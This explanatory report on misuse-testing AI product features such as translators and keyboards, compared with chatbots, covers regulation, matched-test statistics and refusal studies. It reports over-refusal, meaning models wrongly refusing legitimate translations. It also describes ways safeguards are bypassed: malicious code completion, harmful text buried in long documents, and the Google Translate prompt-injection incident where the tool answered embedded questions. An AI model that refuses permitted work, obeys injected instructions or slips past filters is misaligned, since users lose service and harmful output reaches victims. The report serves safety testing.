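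In two cases the report is specific enough to support "stated test". Google formed a team to test new kinds of AI system, including Personal Intelligence, which lets the Gemini app and AI Mode draw on a user's own data. That supports the grade for Personal Intelligence but not for AI Mode in general, because people have to opt in to Personal Intelligence. Google also built automated systems that try to derail the Gemini agent in Chrome. Those tests concern attacks on the user, such as instructions hidden in a web page, so Chrome's grade for misuse doesn't change. Both statements predate Gemini 3.5 Flash and describe the features running on earlier models.

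Google has some good reasons to keep product results private. If it published a table showing that one feature fails much more often than the chatbot, fraudsters would know to use that feature. The commitments that Google and other companies signed at the White House in July 2023 allow some results to be withheld. The companies agreed to publish safety evaluations, but in areas such as dangerous capabilities only as far as was "responsible to publicly disclose", as Fortune (2025) reported.

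Security is a strong reason to withhold the prompts that worked and the weaknesses a company hasn't fixed, but a much weaker reason to withhold the fact that a test took place or a dated statement that a feature passed. Google already reports in its cards that a model met the launch threshold for child safety, without revealing the threshold or the score. It could do the same for AI Mode without giving attackers much help.

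Frequent product changes needn't stop companies from keeping published test results current. Models change quickly too, and Google still published four cards for its Flash models between May and September. A stronger objection is that figures from different products would be hard to compare, because a blank translation box and a spoken refusal are different outcomes. That is a reason to explain how the tests worked. It may also be a reason to start with the few features most people use, since writing a card for every feature would take a lot of work.

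Companies also have an incentive to leave out bad scores, which are embarrassing. An outsider usually can't tell whether a company left out a result from caution or embarrassment. Companies have sometimes published nothing even about whole models. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a model card, which Fortune considered a breach of the 2023 commitments, and published one only in April. Also in April, OpenAI said it didn't plan a technical report for GPT-4.1, according to Fortune.

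A tester who finds no statement can ask the company. The most useful questions are those it could answer without helping an attacker: whether it ran misuse tests on the feature, when and on which model version, whether the feature's normal filters were on, and whether the feature passed. A written yes to the first question would raise the grade to "stated test" if the company lets the tester publish it.

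## Deciding which features need their own test before release

A company about to put a model into a keyboard or a translator can test the new feature for misuse or rely on the tests it has already run on the model. Relying on the existing tests is much cheaper, and for some kinds of harm it is also reasonable.

### The argument for testing only the model

Some crimes, such as building a biological weapon, take rare knowledge and skill. If a developer finds that its most capable model can't supply them, then neither can a weaker version of that model or a feature that gives users only part of what the model can do. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the company's procedure for handling severe risks, follows this reasoning. A model that reaches none of Google's capability thresholds "will be deemed to pose an acceptable level of risk" for further development and release. Google assesses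 a later version in full only if it is meaningfully more capable and the increase could undermine the original conclusion, so putting an unchanged model into a new product doesn't seem to trigger another assessment.

The argument works well for knowledge and skill because of how developers test for them. A good capability test is designed to find the most a model can do. Testers use a version with as few safeguards as possible, give it tools and extra computing time, and try as hard as a determined criminal would. The result is an upper limit for products built on the model, because a product's filters and instructions can hide some of what the model can do but can't add to it.

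A product can make a model capable of more than it was in testing by giving it something new to work with, such as live search results or a collection of specialist documents. Google tries to account for this by testing models with the kinds of software that people are likely to build around them. Translators and keyboards mostly give the model fewer tools, so it should not be able to do more in them than it could in testing. This is less certain for a search page or a coding agent.

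The EU has a more careful version of the argument in its *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025). A developer can treat a model as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model if it meets three conditions for the risk in question:

- The developer foresees no materially different way for the harm to happen.
- The model scores no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible differences.
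- The developer knows of no other difference that could materially increase the risk, including differences in tools and safeguards.

The last condition means a developer can't assume a model is safer just because it is less capable, since a less capable model with weaker safeguards might fail it. The Code is more lenient about the reference model. A model that was on the market before the Code came out in July 2025 can be used as the reference without a full assessment under the Code, as long as the developer knows enough about it and has no reason to think its risks are unacceptable.

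### Why refusals don't carry over

Unlike a limit on what a model can do, its refusals can disappear when a company builds a product around it.

*Measuring What Matters* (Goh, Khoo and colleagues, 2025) cites several studies showing that ordinary steps in building a product can make a model less safe. Further training on harmless, widely used data can unintentionally weaken a model's refusals. Letting the model retrieve documents before it answers can also reduce safety, as can small changes to the system prompt or its length. A company that trains a small model on emails to suggest replies might therefore remove some of its refusals without noticing. The studies date from 2023 to 2025, and newer models may be less affected, but only a test of the finished feature would show that.

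Measurements of a model may also be poorly suited to the product that uses it. CDT and Data & Society, two American non-profits that work on technology policy, made this point in comments on draft US guidance from 2024, using the example of a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. That tendency might be a reasonable sign that the model could manipulate people, but it is hardly relevant to a feature that sets reminders. The model's test would then exaggerate the feature's risk, so separate tests can also clear a feature for release.

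The argument from capability also doesn't help with crimes that take no rare skill, because any current chatbot is capable enough to write a threat or a fake message from a bank. Google's framework isn't meant to cover these crimes. Its misuse thresholds concern weapons, cyberattacks and large-scale manipulation, and it leaves other harms to the company's general safety work.

### When the main model crosses a threshold

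Once the main model reaches a capability threshold, the developer can no longer argue that the model lacks the dangerous ability and must instead show that safeguards keep people from using that ability. Those safeguards may not carry over to the next product.

Google's framework changes in the same way at this point. Before release, Google has to judge whether its safeguards have reduced the risk to an acceptable level. It may consider how often the model refuses, how well it resists attempts to bypass its safeguards, how widely it will be available, and whether other companies' models offer the same ability with less protection. At a critical level, Google also prepares a safety case, a structured argument that the release is safe enough. The April 2026 version of the framework added a lower tier, Tracked Capability Levels, so Google can now have to consider safeguards earlier. For chemical,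 biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the lower tier covers help with attacks that would do significant but not severe harm.

Google describes this process as tailoring safeguards "to each risk and use case". That allows for testing each product separately, but the framework doesn't require it.

Each feature probably needs its own test, at least if it can pass on the model's dangerous ability. Suppose a chatbot blocks 99% of requests for help with a cyberattack, and a writing assistant on the same model blocks 80%. The average is 89.5%, but anyone seeking that help who has tried both will use the writing assistant, so the public's real protection is closer to 80%. A developer could exempt a feature that runs on a much smaller model if it showed that the model is below the threshold for dangerous ability, which a few benchmarks might show quickly.

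### Are separate tests worth the cost?

A narrow feature such as autocomplete may not be worth testing separately. Someone planning a complex crime needs long answers and a chance to ask follow-up questions, and can look for both in a chatbot or a downloadable model without filters.

Testing every feature separately could also take a lot of time. Samwald and colleagues consider at least 20 working days appropriate for most evaluations of the severe risks in the Code. If a company with ten features released four new models a year, spending 20 days on each feature with each model would take 800 working days a year, or more than three teams working full time. Few people can judge whether an answer about biology is dangerous, and testing a keyboard would leave them less time to test the main model. Under the Code, developers needn't repeat assessments that are still appropriate.

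This is convincing for weapons and most complex hacking, as long as the main model is below the thresholds. It is much less convincing for harms that take only a sentence or a picture. In late 2025 and early 2026, users of the social network X could ask Grok, its built-in chatbot, to alter photos of real people. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) reports that a photo and a few words were enough to undress children, and that users created and spread at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. The requests took no skill, and users could share the images on the same platform that produced them.

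The number of users matters too. ChatGPT's search function alone has 159.1 million users in the EU, according to *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026). If one in 100,000 of them misused it each month, that would be about 1,600 cases. Scale is a good reason for a test when a feature makes abuse quicker or more convincing, or makes it available to people who would never have looked for a special tool, such as bored teenagers. Features that are on by default are especially likely to reach those people. Scale alone isn't a sufficient reason, because people can type abuse without any help.

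Children can be a feature's users, its victims or both. Vergnolle found that X's risk reports treated protecting minors mostly as checking ages and controlling children's access to the platform. Those measures don't protect a child whose photo an adult uploads. As of 5 December 2026, no published result was found on how much children misuse AI features outside chatbots.

### A decision procedure

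The procedure below assigns each feature one of three levels of testing. The first is a full, matched test, which tries to achieve the same harmful aims through the feature and the company's chatbot and compares how often each fails. The second is a short check, with a few dozen attempts at the harms most relevant to the feature's output. At the third level, the company relies on its tests of the underlying model and records why that is enough.

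A feature needs a full test, regardless of the answers below, if its model has crossed a dangerous-capability threshold and the feature could give users access to that capability.

1. **Can the output be free text?** Count images and speech as free output too. If the feature can offer only a few words or a fixed set of choices, start with "rely on the model's tests" and skip the question about filters. Try the feature before answering, because Google Translate was also supposed only to translate.
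2. **Do the chat filters apply?** Check the chatbot's safety instructions and refusal training as well. If the company can show that all of these cover the feature, start with a short check. If something is missing or nobody knows, the feature needs a full test.
3. **Can users avoid it?** Find out whether it is on by default and how easily people can turn it off.
4. **Who uses it?** Include the people it could be used against, such as those in photos that users upload.

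If users can't easily avoid the feature, or if children are likely to be among its users or victims, the result moves up one step, either from relying on the model to a short check or from a short check to a full test. It moves up only one step even if both are true, because otherwise almost every feature on a phone would need a full test, and the procedure wouldn't help anyone decide what to test first.

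The table applies the procedure to two features, assuming that neither model has crossed a threshold.

| Question | Typed suggestions on a phone keyboard | Follow-up questions in a translator |
|---|---|---|
| Can the output be free text? | No, only a few words at a time | Yes, much like a chatbot |
| Do the chat filters apply? | Skipped | Unknown to an outsider |
| Can users avoid it? | They may have to find a setting | Yes, by not pressing the button |
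| Who uses it? | Almost anyone with a phone, including children | Travellers, students and people who receive messages in other languages |
| Result | Short check | Full test |

For the keyboard, the tester could type the beginnings of some threats and insults and see whether the suggestions make them worse. The tester wouldn't need to ask about nerve agents. If the company later added a button that rewrites whole messages, the output would be free-form, and the tester would have to go through the questions again.

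The translator's result depends mostly on the missing information about filters. If the company showed that all of its chatbot's safeguards covered the follow-up button, a short check would be enough, unless many users were schoolchildren. A company can avoid some testing by finding out which safeguards each feature has.

Under this procedure, Grok's image editing would have needed a full test, because it produced free-form output and worked on photos of other people. This is weak evidence for the procedure, since anyone designing one after the scandal would make sure it caught Grok. The one-step rule and the few dozen attempts are also matters of judgement. A company that finds serious failures in its short checks should test more features in full.

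### What European rules require

The EU's Code of Practice is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. The chairs who drafted its safety chapter assumed that it would cover only about five to 15 companies, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*. The chapter is for providers of models "and not AI systems", the Act's term for products such as chatbots and translators.

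Even so, when a developer that signs the Code tests its model for dangerous abilities, the test must "match the expected use context", for example by giving the model the same tools as the product. The developer must consider products it is planning and known products that use similar models. A company that intends to put its model into a search page should therefore test the model with search. But this duty is meant to establish what the model can do, and a company could fulfil it without checking whether the finished search page refuses harmful requests.

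Developers must also test safeguards to the extent that their decision to release the model depends on them, including against people who try to get past them. If that decision depends on filters in several products, a sensible reading is that the company has to test the filters in all of them. The Code doesn't state this explicitly, and a company might argue that one test of a shared filter is enough.

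The Code also applies to features after release. A developer must monitor its model inside its own products, and update its report to the EU's AI Office if changes in how products use the model materially undermine its case that the risks are acceptable. The report must include the system prompt. The research organisation GovAI's analysis, *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, interprets this to mean the prompts for all the developer's own products that use the model.

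An outside tester may see little of this, because the full report goes to the AI Office. The company has to publish a summary only if one is needed to assess or reduce the risks, and it doesn't have to publish one for a model that counts as similarly safe or safer. So inherited assessments, which outsiders have most reason to check, may be the hardest to find.

The EU's rules for large online services apply to features more directly. Article 34 of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022) requires very large platforms and search engines to assess their risks every year and "prior to deploying functionalities that are likely to have a critical impact" on those risks. The assessment must cover the service and its "related systems", and the risks include harm to children's rights. A new AI feature on a large platform can clearly fall under this duty, but Article 34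 requires a risk assessment and doesn't prescribe a misuse test.

Which features need their own test depends largely on what counts as a critical impact, and Grok is an important case. In January 2026, the European Commission opened an investigation into X, partly to determine whether X had assessed the risks of Grok's functions and sent the Commission a report before adding those functions to the platform (*Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). Vergnolle found no mention of Grok in any of X's three annual risk reports and argues that it belonged there, either as part of X or as a related system. The Commission may not agree, and the trade news site PPC Land pointed out that opening a case doesn't prejudge its outcome.

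For other platforms, a tester can look up a feature in the risk reports. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) describes a public library that connects to an AI assistant and returns passages with page references. A search for a feature's name may find nothing because the report covers it under a broader heading, so the tester should read the report before concluding that the company left the feature out.

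The law can also clearly cover one feature of a product while its application to another is uncertain. On 31 August 2026, the EU designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine, and OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the additional duties, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. Vermeulen and Lemoine say the designation rests on ChatGPT's search function. They think there is a case for treating ordinary chat as a related system, but the question is unsettled. OpenAI may therefore have a clearer legal duty to assess its search answers than its chats, although misuse testing usually starts with chat.

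### British and American guidance

Ofcom, which enforces Britain's Online Safety Act, also told companies in a November 2024 open letter that a generative AI tool counts as a search service if it can search more than one website or database. Under the Act, search services must reassess the risk of illegal content before they significantly change their design or operation. This requirement covers AI answers on a search page, but a translator or keyboard that doesn't search the web wouldn't count as a search service.

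American guidance has focused on models. In 2024 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a first draft of voluntary guidance on misuse, NIST AI 800-1, for developers of general-purpose models. The draft acknowledges that "Misuse risks are not a product of a model alone", but the other factors it mentions are criminals' motives and society's defences, not the products built on the model. CDT and Data & Society asked NIST to recommend red teaming under realistic conditions. They argued that if a company plans to release a model with a filter or a search tool, the red team should have the same filter or tool. This would bring the guidance much closer to testing features. These comments concern only the first draft, so anyone who relies on NIST's guidance should check the latest version.

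### Testing whole applications in Singapore

Singapore's government technology agency, GovTech, has tried testing finished applications. Goh and colleagues, most of whom work at GovTech, describe a pilot with two chatbots that the agency was preparing to release to outside users. The testers sent prompts to each chatbot with its instructions, documents and filters in place, and looked only at its responses.

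The team first chose the harms that mattered for a government service: undesirable content, unqualified specialist advice and political content. They could then leave out tests that didn't suit a particular application. For example, a chatbot that teaches biology should answer medical questions, so the team could skip the medical advice tests for it. They wrote 1,600 basic prompts and used templates for getting past safeguards to turn them into 33,600 harder ones. Another language model judged whether the chatbots had refused.

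The two chatbots responded quite differently because of how their developers had set them up, which is further evidence against relying on one test for several products. The tests also found problems early enough for the developers to address them before release. Goh and colleagues present this testing as a supplement to the model developers' own tests. They add that a poor score needn't prevent a release, because measures outside the model, such as requiring users to log in, can make attacks less likely.

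The pilot weakens the objection that separate tests take too much work. Once a team has the prompts and an automated judge, testing another application takes much less work, which is why GovTech has been developing Litmus, a shared testing platform. But both applications in the pilot were chatbots, and a keyboard's blank suggestions would be hard to score with the same judge.

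## Building a test that compares chat with another feature

A matched test uses the same harmful aims for a chatbot and another feature. Many test sets exist, but most consist of single requests to a chatbot, so the tester usually has to write new items.

### Why existing test sets don't transfer directly

*Automated Safety Evaluations Across 20 Large Language Models* (Contreras, 2025) used a typical format, in which each of 20 models received 250 separate prompts and an AI rater marked every answer as a pass or a fail. If a tester pasted a similar prompt asking for help with a scam into a translator, it would probably return the same request in French. A scorer looking for refusals would record a failure, although the translation would not help a fraudster. The same scorer might also record a pass whenever autocomplete suggested nothing.

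*Gaps in the Safety Evaluation of Generative AI* (Rauh, Marchal and colleagues, 2024) reviewed more than 200 safety evaluations published between January 2018 and December 2023. The vast majority covered only text. The team found four evaluations of audio output and none of video, a shortage they called the "modality gap". Most evaluations also examined a model's output in isolation from the people and products that use it, and few covered malicious use. These last two findings matter more than the modality gap for translation tools and email assistants, because both produce text.

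The review can't show how large the gaps are today. In July 2025, Contreras restated the finding about modalities but took it from the same review, so it isn't a second measurement.

MLCommons, a consortium of companies and academic researchers that publishes some of the most widely used safety benchmarks, also began with chat. *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (Vidgen, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial version with 43,090 prompts and a single use case, an adult chatting in English with a general-purpose assistant. It tested seven of the 13 hazards on its list. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes the first full version, which covered 12 hazards but was still for general-purpose chatbots, with one written prompt and one written answer at a time.

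By June 2026 the AILuminate benchmark had grown to cover English, French and some Chinese, and MLCommons' *Expanding AILuminate* described a pilot set of more than 7,000 prompts that combine text with images. MLCommons also has a benchmark for deliberate attempts to get past safeguards, and its paper *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security* mentions a standard in development for AI agents. As of 5 December 2026, no published AILuminate result was found for a translator, a keyboard, a search answer or a voice assistant.

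A tester building a matched test can still use AILuminate's definitions of harm, even where its prompts don't suit the feature. The definitions still apply because AILuminate counts answers that break a written standard, whether or not they contain a refusal.

### Whether refusals carry over between tasks

The test needs new items because a model that refuses a harmful request in one form may not refuse it in another. Several studies have compared forms, and the differences are often large.

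*RMCBench* (Chen, Ning and colleagues, 2024) tested 11 models with 473 prompts that asked for malicious code. Of these, 282 described the program in words, and the other 191 supplied malicious code and asked the model to complete it or translate it into another programming language. On average, the models refused 40.4% of the prompts in words but only 11.5% of those that supplied code (15.4% for completion and 7.3% for translation). All 11 models refused less often when they received code, and GPT-4's refusal rate dropped from 53.9% to 8.9%.

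RMCBench isn't a matched test, because its two groups of prompts don't ask for the same programs. The worded prompts also include 100 with text meant to defeat the model's safeguards. These don't explain the 29-point gap in refusal rates, since the average for worded prompts is slightly higher without them, at about 42.7%. Vocabulary may explain some of the gap. The models refused 60.8% of the prompts that used openly malicious terms and 28.4% of those that only described what the program would do. Code rarely includes a statement of its purpose, so 28.4% is probably the fairer comparison, and it reduces the gap to 17 points. Someone who already has a complete malicious program also gains less from a translation of it than a beginner gains from a new program.

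Later results are mixed on whether harmful requests succeed more often in code or in ordinary language. *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (Young and Moody, 2026) reviewed 13 sets of malicious-code prompts, including RMCBench. One of them, JAWS-Bench (2025), tested seven models as coding agents. The agents accepted 61% of requests made in words, while attacks that started from partly written malicious code succeeded about 71% of the time with one file and 75% with several. This comparison is rough because accepting a request is not the same as completing an attack. In RedCode (2024), by contrast, agents rejected risky instructions less often when they were written in ordinary language than in code.

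Young and Moody warn against comparing refusal rates from different test sets because the prompts and scoring vary too much. They also report their own unpublished study, which is closer to a matched test. In it, 13 coding models refused nearly all requests for harmful information but refused matched requests for working code 4.5 to 71.8 percentage points less often. That range is too wide for a tester to apply a typical gap from the literature to a new product.

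The task also affects how often a model declines legitimate work. In *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026) gave Meta's small model Llama 3.1 8B various tasks involving sensitive text. It wrongly refused 36.7% of translations, 27.7% of requests to judge a text's sentiment, 6.5% of requests to draft a message and none of the questions about a supplied document. The tasks didn't all use the same texts, and the translation figure comes from only 49 prompts. The paper also counts every refusal to translate as a mistake, however harmful the text, though a company worried about fraud might consider some of those refusals correct.

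Long documents create a different problem, because the harmful aim may not appear in any one place. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) tested two small models with extra safety training. Both gave only safe answers when the request stated the aim directly. When they had to infer it from scattered fragments, 18% of one model's answers and 45% of the other's were unsafe. A good score on direct requests is therefore weak evidence that a feature that summarises long files is safe.

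### The steps of a matched test

1. Choose harmful aims that someone could plausibly pursue through both surfaces. For an email assistant, fraud and harassment are better choices than nuclear weapons. Write down in advance what a harmful output would contain.
2. Recast each aim in the form natural to the surface. The chatbot gets a request, the translator gets a text, autocomplete gets the opening of a message, and a summariser gets a document.
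3. Run the items in the released products, with their normal filters and settings. Mix the order of the items, and record the date, language, type of account and model version, if known.
4. Repeat each item several times, because the same input can produce different outputs.
5. Score the harm in the output, whether or not the product refused.
6. Add legitimate items that resemble the harmful ones, to measure over-refusal.

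Recasting takes the most care. Meguimtsop and Acuna (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Help with Scientific Misconduct Requests and What to Do*, turned instructions to help with research misconduct into questions about whether the act was acceptable. Across eight models, refusals rose from 52% to 88% (a 36-point increase, 95% interval 29.7 to 42.2). The study is a good model for a matched test in most respects, with paired items, two AI judges and harmless versions for comparison, but the rewrite also changed what the user was asking for. Someone who asks whether it is acceptable to write a misleading methods section wants an opinion, not the section itself. In a matched test, both versions should be requests for the same harmful result.

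It also helps to give the chatbot the feature's version of each item, such as by asking it to translate the same text the translator was given. If the chatbot complies as often as the translator does, most of the gap probably comes from the task. If the chatbot declines and the translator complies, the translator may lack one of the chatbot's safeguards, which would give the company a specific problem to fix.

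Testers should put equal effort into testing both features. All 39 models in MLCommons' tests did worse under deliberate attack than in ordinary use, and Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) highlights the same drop. If a tester scored the chatbot on ordinary requests but spent a week trying to defeat the translator's safeguards, much of the gap between their scores would come from the extra effort.

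Account monitoring can also distort the comparison. A few hundred harmful requests from one account may lead the company to restrict that account, and whichever feature the tester tried second would then look safer. Alternating between the features or arranging the test with the company beforehand reduces this problem. Warnings and blocks belong in the results, but separately from the scores for individual outputs.

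Repeated runs should include a few ways of wording the same item. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) found that Llama 2 13B refused to judge whether text was offensive 74% of the time when the instructions didn't force a choice of answer. When the task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another, the wording made little or no difference.

The tester also needs a rule for turning several runs into one result. Someone who wants harmful help can try again, so a sensible rule is to count an item as failed if any run gives that help. A product that fails one run in ten would fail about 41% of items over five runs. The tester therefore has to use the same number of runs for chat and the other feature, and should publish that number with the result.

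Translation shows most clearly why refusals are the wrong thing to score. Language models often refuse to translate unsafe text, while conventional services such as Google Cloud's typically translate it, according to *Aligning Large Language Models to Low-Resource Languages through LLM-Based Selective Translation* (2025). Counting refusals would make the conventional service look dangerous even where its output gives the user nothing new. It is better to score whether the output contains usable harmful material and how much it adds to what the user typed. Translating a threat into the victim's language may add a lot, whereas autocompleting the obvious last word of an insult adds very little.

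The test includes legitimate requests because a feature that refused everything would never produce anything harmful. Meguimtsop and Acuna tried two sets of system instructions that raised refusals of misconduct requests from 58% to 87% and 86%, respectively. False refusals of legitimate requests also rose, from 2% to 6% and 4%. Without the legitimate requests, the two sets would have looked almost equally good, and the results would not have shown that both refused honest researchers more often.

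### Calculating the gap

In this invented example, a tester gives 300 matched items to a chatbot and another feature. An output fails if it contains the harm described in advance.

| | Feature fails | Feature passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Chat fails** | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| **Chat passes** | 20 | 274 | 294 |
| **Total** | 24 | 276 | 300 |

Chat fails on 2% of the items and the feature on 8%, a gap of 6 percentage points. To see how much of that gap could be chance, the tester looks at the 22 items where the two results differ. Only the feature fails on 20 of these, and only chat fails on the other 2. The tester leaves out the 4 items that both fail and the 274 that both pass, because they show no difference between chat and the feature.

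If the two surfaces were equally safe, each of those 22 items would be like a coin toss. A split of 20 to 2 or more lopsided, in either direction, would happen by chance about once in 8,000 tries. McNemar's test, a standard method for paired results, is based on this idea.

The same numbers give a range for the size of the gap:

- Gap: (20 − 2) / 300 = 6%
- Standard error: √(22 − 18² / 300) / 300 ≈ 1.5 points
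- 95% interval: 6 ± 1.96 × 1.5, or about 3 to 9 points

The standard error measures how much the gap would typically vary if the tester repeated the test with new items of the same kind. Treating the results as two separate groups of 300 would give a wider interval, about 2.5 to 9.5 points. Pairing narrows the interval because some aims are harder to refuse than others, and both surfaces are tested on the same aims.

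Three hundred items are enough to detect a gap this large but not a small one. If 11 items had failed only in the feature and 5 only in chat, the gap would be 2 points and the interval would run from about −0.6 to 4.6, so the tester couldn't say which surface was safer.

The calculation also assumes that the items are independent. If the tester wrote 30 aims and made ten versions of each, one weakness could cause ten failures, and the interval would be too narrow. Counting five runs of 300 items as 1,500 results would be the same mistake. Treating each aim, with all its versions and runs, as one unit avoids both problems.

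The interval also doesn't cover harms that the tester left out. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (Gaikwad, 2026) recommends that benchmarks declare which languages, jurisdictions and settings they don't represent. A matched test should do the same.

### What no failures means

If the feature had passed all 300 items, its true failure rate could still be about 1%. At that rate, the chance of passing all 300 is 0.99^300, or about 5%, and the chance is higher at any lower failure rate. If people tried to misuse the feature 100,000 times a month with similar requests, a 1% failure rate would mean 1,000 failures a month.

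Dividing three by the number of items gives a quick estimate of this upper limit. Maskey and colleagues saw no wrong refusals on 30 document questions, so the true rate could be as high as about 10%. Gaikwad's slightly more cautious method gives an upper limit of 7.1% when there are no failures in 50 items. AILuminate's top grade is only for systems that fail no more than 0.1% of the time, and a tester would need about 3,000 items without a failure to support a claim that a system meets that standard.

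### Common errors

A feature can pass a test item only because it misunderstood the request. Gaikwad found this problem when testing Llama 3.1 8B in several languages. The model reproduced English song lyrics on request but couldn't write fluent lyrics in Yoruba, so Gaikwad dropped the copyright items from the results. RedVox, a test of voice models, calls such a result "safe by accident". It protects people for now, but the protection may disappear when the company installs a better model.

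Misunderstandings can also inflate the failure count. Chen and colleagues checked a sample of answers by hand and found 38 that were garbled, incomplete or off the point. GPT-4, the judge, had labelled 27 of them harmful. The safest approach is to put unclear outputs in their own category and report the gap between chat and the other feature with and without them. The legitimate items also help identify misunderstandings, because a feature that can't handle an ordinary message probably didn't understand the harmful one either.

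Another error is to test the API instead of the product. The product's own instructions and filters may make it safer than the API result suggests, but it may also be less safe. Ghosh and colleagues point out that developers can add safeguards to systems they offer through an API, and a product that runs the model another way might not have them. JAWS-Bench found that attacks on a model inside a coding agent succeeded about 1.6 times as often as attacks on the model alone. An API test can't establish that there is a gap between two products, though it can help explain one.

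Relying on one model as the judge is also risky. AILuminate uses several, partly because a single judge might favour models from its own developer. Even so, the judges' mistakes were the largest source of error that Ghosh and colleagues observed. They had designed the system to miss as few harmful answers as possible, so it wrongly flagged many harmless ones.

The choice of judge can matter a great deal. In MalwareBench, another of the sets that Young and Moody reviewed, GPT-4o agreed with human experts on about 80% of answers and the smaller GPT-4o mini on about 67%. Young and Moody recommend panels of judges from different companies, such as five judges deciding by majority. They also want studies to publish Fleiss' kappa, which measures how much more often judges agree than they would by chance. None of the 13 sets reported it or a similar statistic for its refusal labels. A judge may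 also refuse to score some answers on safety grounds, as happened when Maskey and colleagues checked their results with a second model. That model agreed on 95.2% of the answers it did score.

When failures are rare, even a good judge can distort the failure rate. If a judge wrongly flagged 2% of the chatbot's 294 harmless outputs in the invented example, it would add about six false failures and double the chatbot's failure rate. Only 26 of the 300 items failed in either chat or the other feature, so people can read all of those outputs in an afternoon. They should also read a random sample of the passes, especially from features that produce fragments, because a judge that works well on full chat answers may miss the harm in half a sentence.

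## Testing translation

Misuse testers have to answer three separate questions about a translation tool: whether it should translate harmful text faithfully, whether someone can make it do something other than translate, and whether it helps fraud or propaganda reach people in other languages. Testers who merge these questions can get absurd results, such as recording a safety failure when the tool accurately translates a death threat into English for the police.

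### Should a translator render harmful text faithfully?

Courts have the clearest rule on translating offensive language. U.S. Courts standards require contract interpreters in federal cases to interpret without altering, omitting or adding anything. The *Certification Interpreter Standard of Performance and Professional Responsibility* explicitly applies this to obscenities and other offensive language. Those words may be the evidence, so an interpreter who softened them could affect the verdict. Journalists who quote an extremist's speech need the same accuracy.

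Content moderators need to translate toxic posts in bulk. *Translate, then Detect* (2025), a study from Meta, compared ways of finding such posts in 17 languages. One approach was to translate posts into English and run an English classifier on them. In 13 of 16 languages, this beat the best classifier that worked in the original language but had not been trained on similar posts. But the safety-trained model Llama 3.1 8B refused to translate some toxic posts, so the classifier could not check them. Further training on translation reduced refusals in every language. People checked a sample of the refused posts and found that the retrained model had translated all of them. The same training would also help propagandists, because it reduces refusals for everyone.

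Refusals may also affect some groups more than others. Im, Yuan and Färber (2026), in *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models*, asked nine models to rewrite hate speech without the hate. The models refused disproportionately often when the text attacked people for their nationality, religion or political ideology. The study didn't test translation, but if AI translators refuse in the same pattern, some victims would find it harder than others to learn what an abusive message means.

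In *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks*, Chu, Qu and colleagues (2026) argue instead that a model should stop when it encounters harmful text, as a conscientious human translator would. They say one professional code requires translators to refuse material that could harm the public interest. They also cite a US case in which a man's support for Al Qaeda included translating extremist books and videos.

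One experiment combined 1,357 harmful texts with nine harmless tasks and gave them to nine models. Translation produced harmful output most often, in 51% of cases on average, compared with 40% for summarising and 32% for polishing. The translation rate was 61% for Gemini 3 Pro and 96% for the open model Qwen3.

An automated moderation tool judged the outputs, so an accurate translation of a hateful text would normally count as a failure. The 51% is therefore closer to a measure of how often the models completed the translation than of how often they caused harm. Chu and colleagues also used general-purpose models that they told to translate, and a finished translation product might behave differently.

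Faithful translation seems the right default for threats, insults, scams and propaganda, because the people who most need to understand such texts are often their targets. Faithfully translating detailed weapons instructions is much harder to defend, because it could give a dangerous ability to someone who can't read the original. A company could reasonably draw the line elsewhere, but it needs to draw one so that testers can tell whether translating a given text counts as a pass or a failure.

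A company that decides to block some texts also has to find them inside longer documents. Chu and colleagues tried several filters on 94 hateful texts. When Meta's filter, Llama Guard 3, checked the texts on their own, GPT-5.2 produced no harmful translations. When each text was placed inside a longer, otherwise harmless document, the rate of harmful translations rose to 76%. Checking the document in pieces of up to 300 words lowered the rate to 3%. With OpenAI's moderation tool, the rate was about 5% even when the tool checked the whole document at once. A test that uses only short messages could therefore make a document translator look far safer than it is.

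### The Google Translate incident of February 2026

Google moved Translate to its Gemini models in December 2025. By early February, a Tumblr user called Argumate had found that when a text contained a question and an instruction to answer it, Translate sometimes answered the question instead of just translating it.

The fullest account is *Prompt injection in Google Translate reveals base model behaviors behind task-specific fine-tuning* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. Its writer repeated Argumate's tests on 7 February, using a desktop browser and a US connection. All of them worked except a question about Google's founders, which Translate refused to answer. A question about whether the system was conscious worked in only about half of attempts. The behaviour appeared in translations from several languages into English but not from English into other languages.

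Some readers of the post couldn't reproduce the behaviour at all. One commenter, drawing on other people's reports and a few devices, described it as "50/50 on desktop and not a thing on mobile". The 50% seems to describe where the behaviour appeared, so it isn't a second measurement of how often one question worked.

Results differed partly because people were using different modes of Google Translate. According to Android Authority, the behaviour appeared only in the new Advanced mode, and switching to Classic mode avoided it. *Google Translate PWNED* reports that Haines got an ordinary translation because Google hadn't offered Advanced mode on the account used. Haines adds that the mode launched first in the US and India. A tester outside those countries could have made hundreds of attempts, seen no failures and wrongly concluded that Translate was safe.

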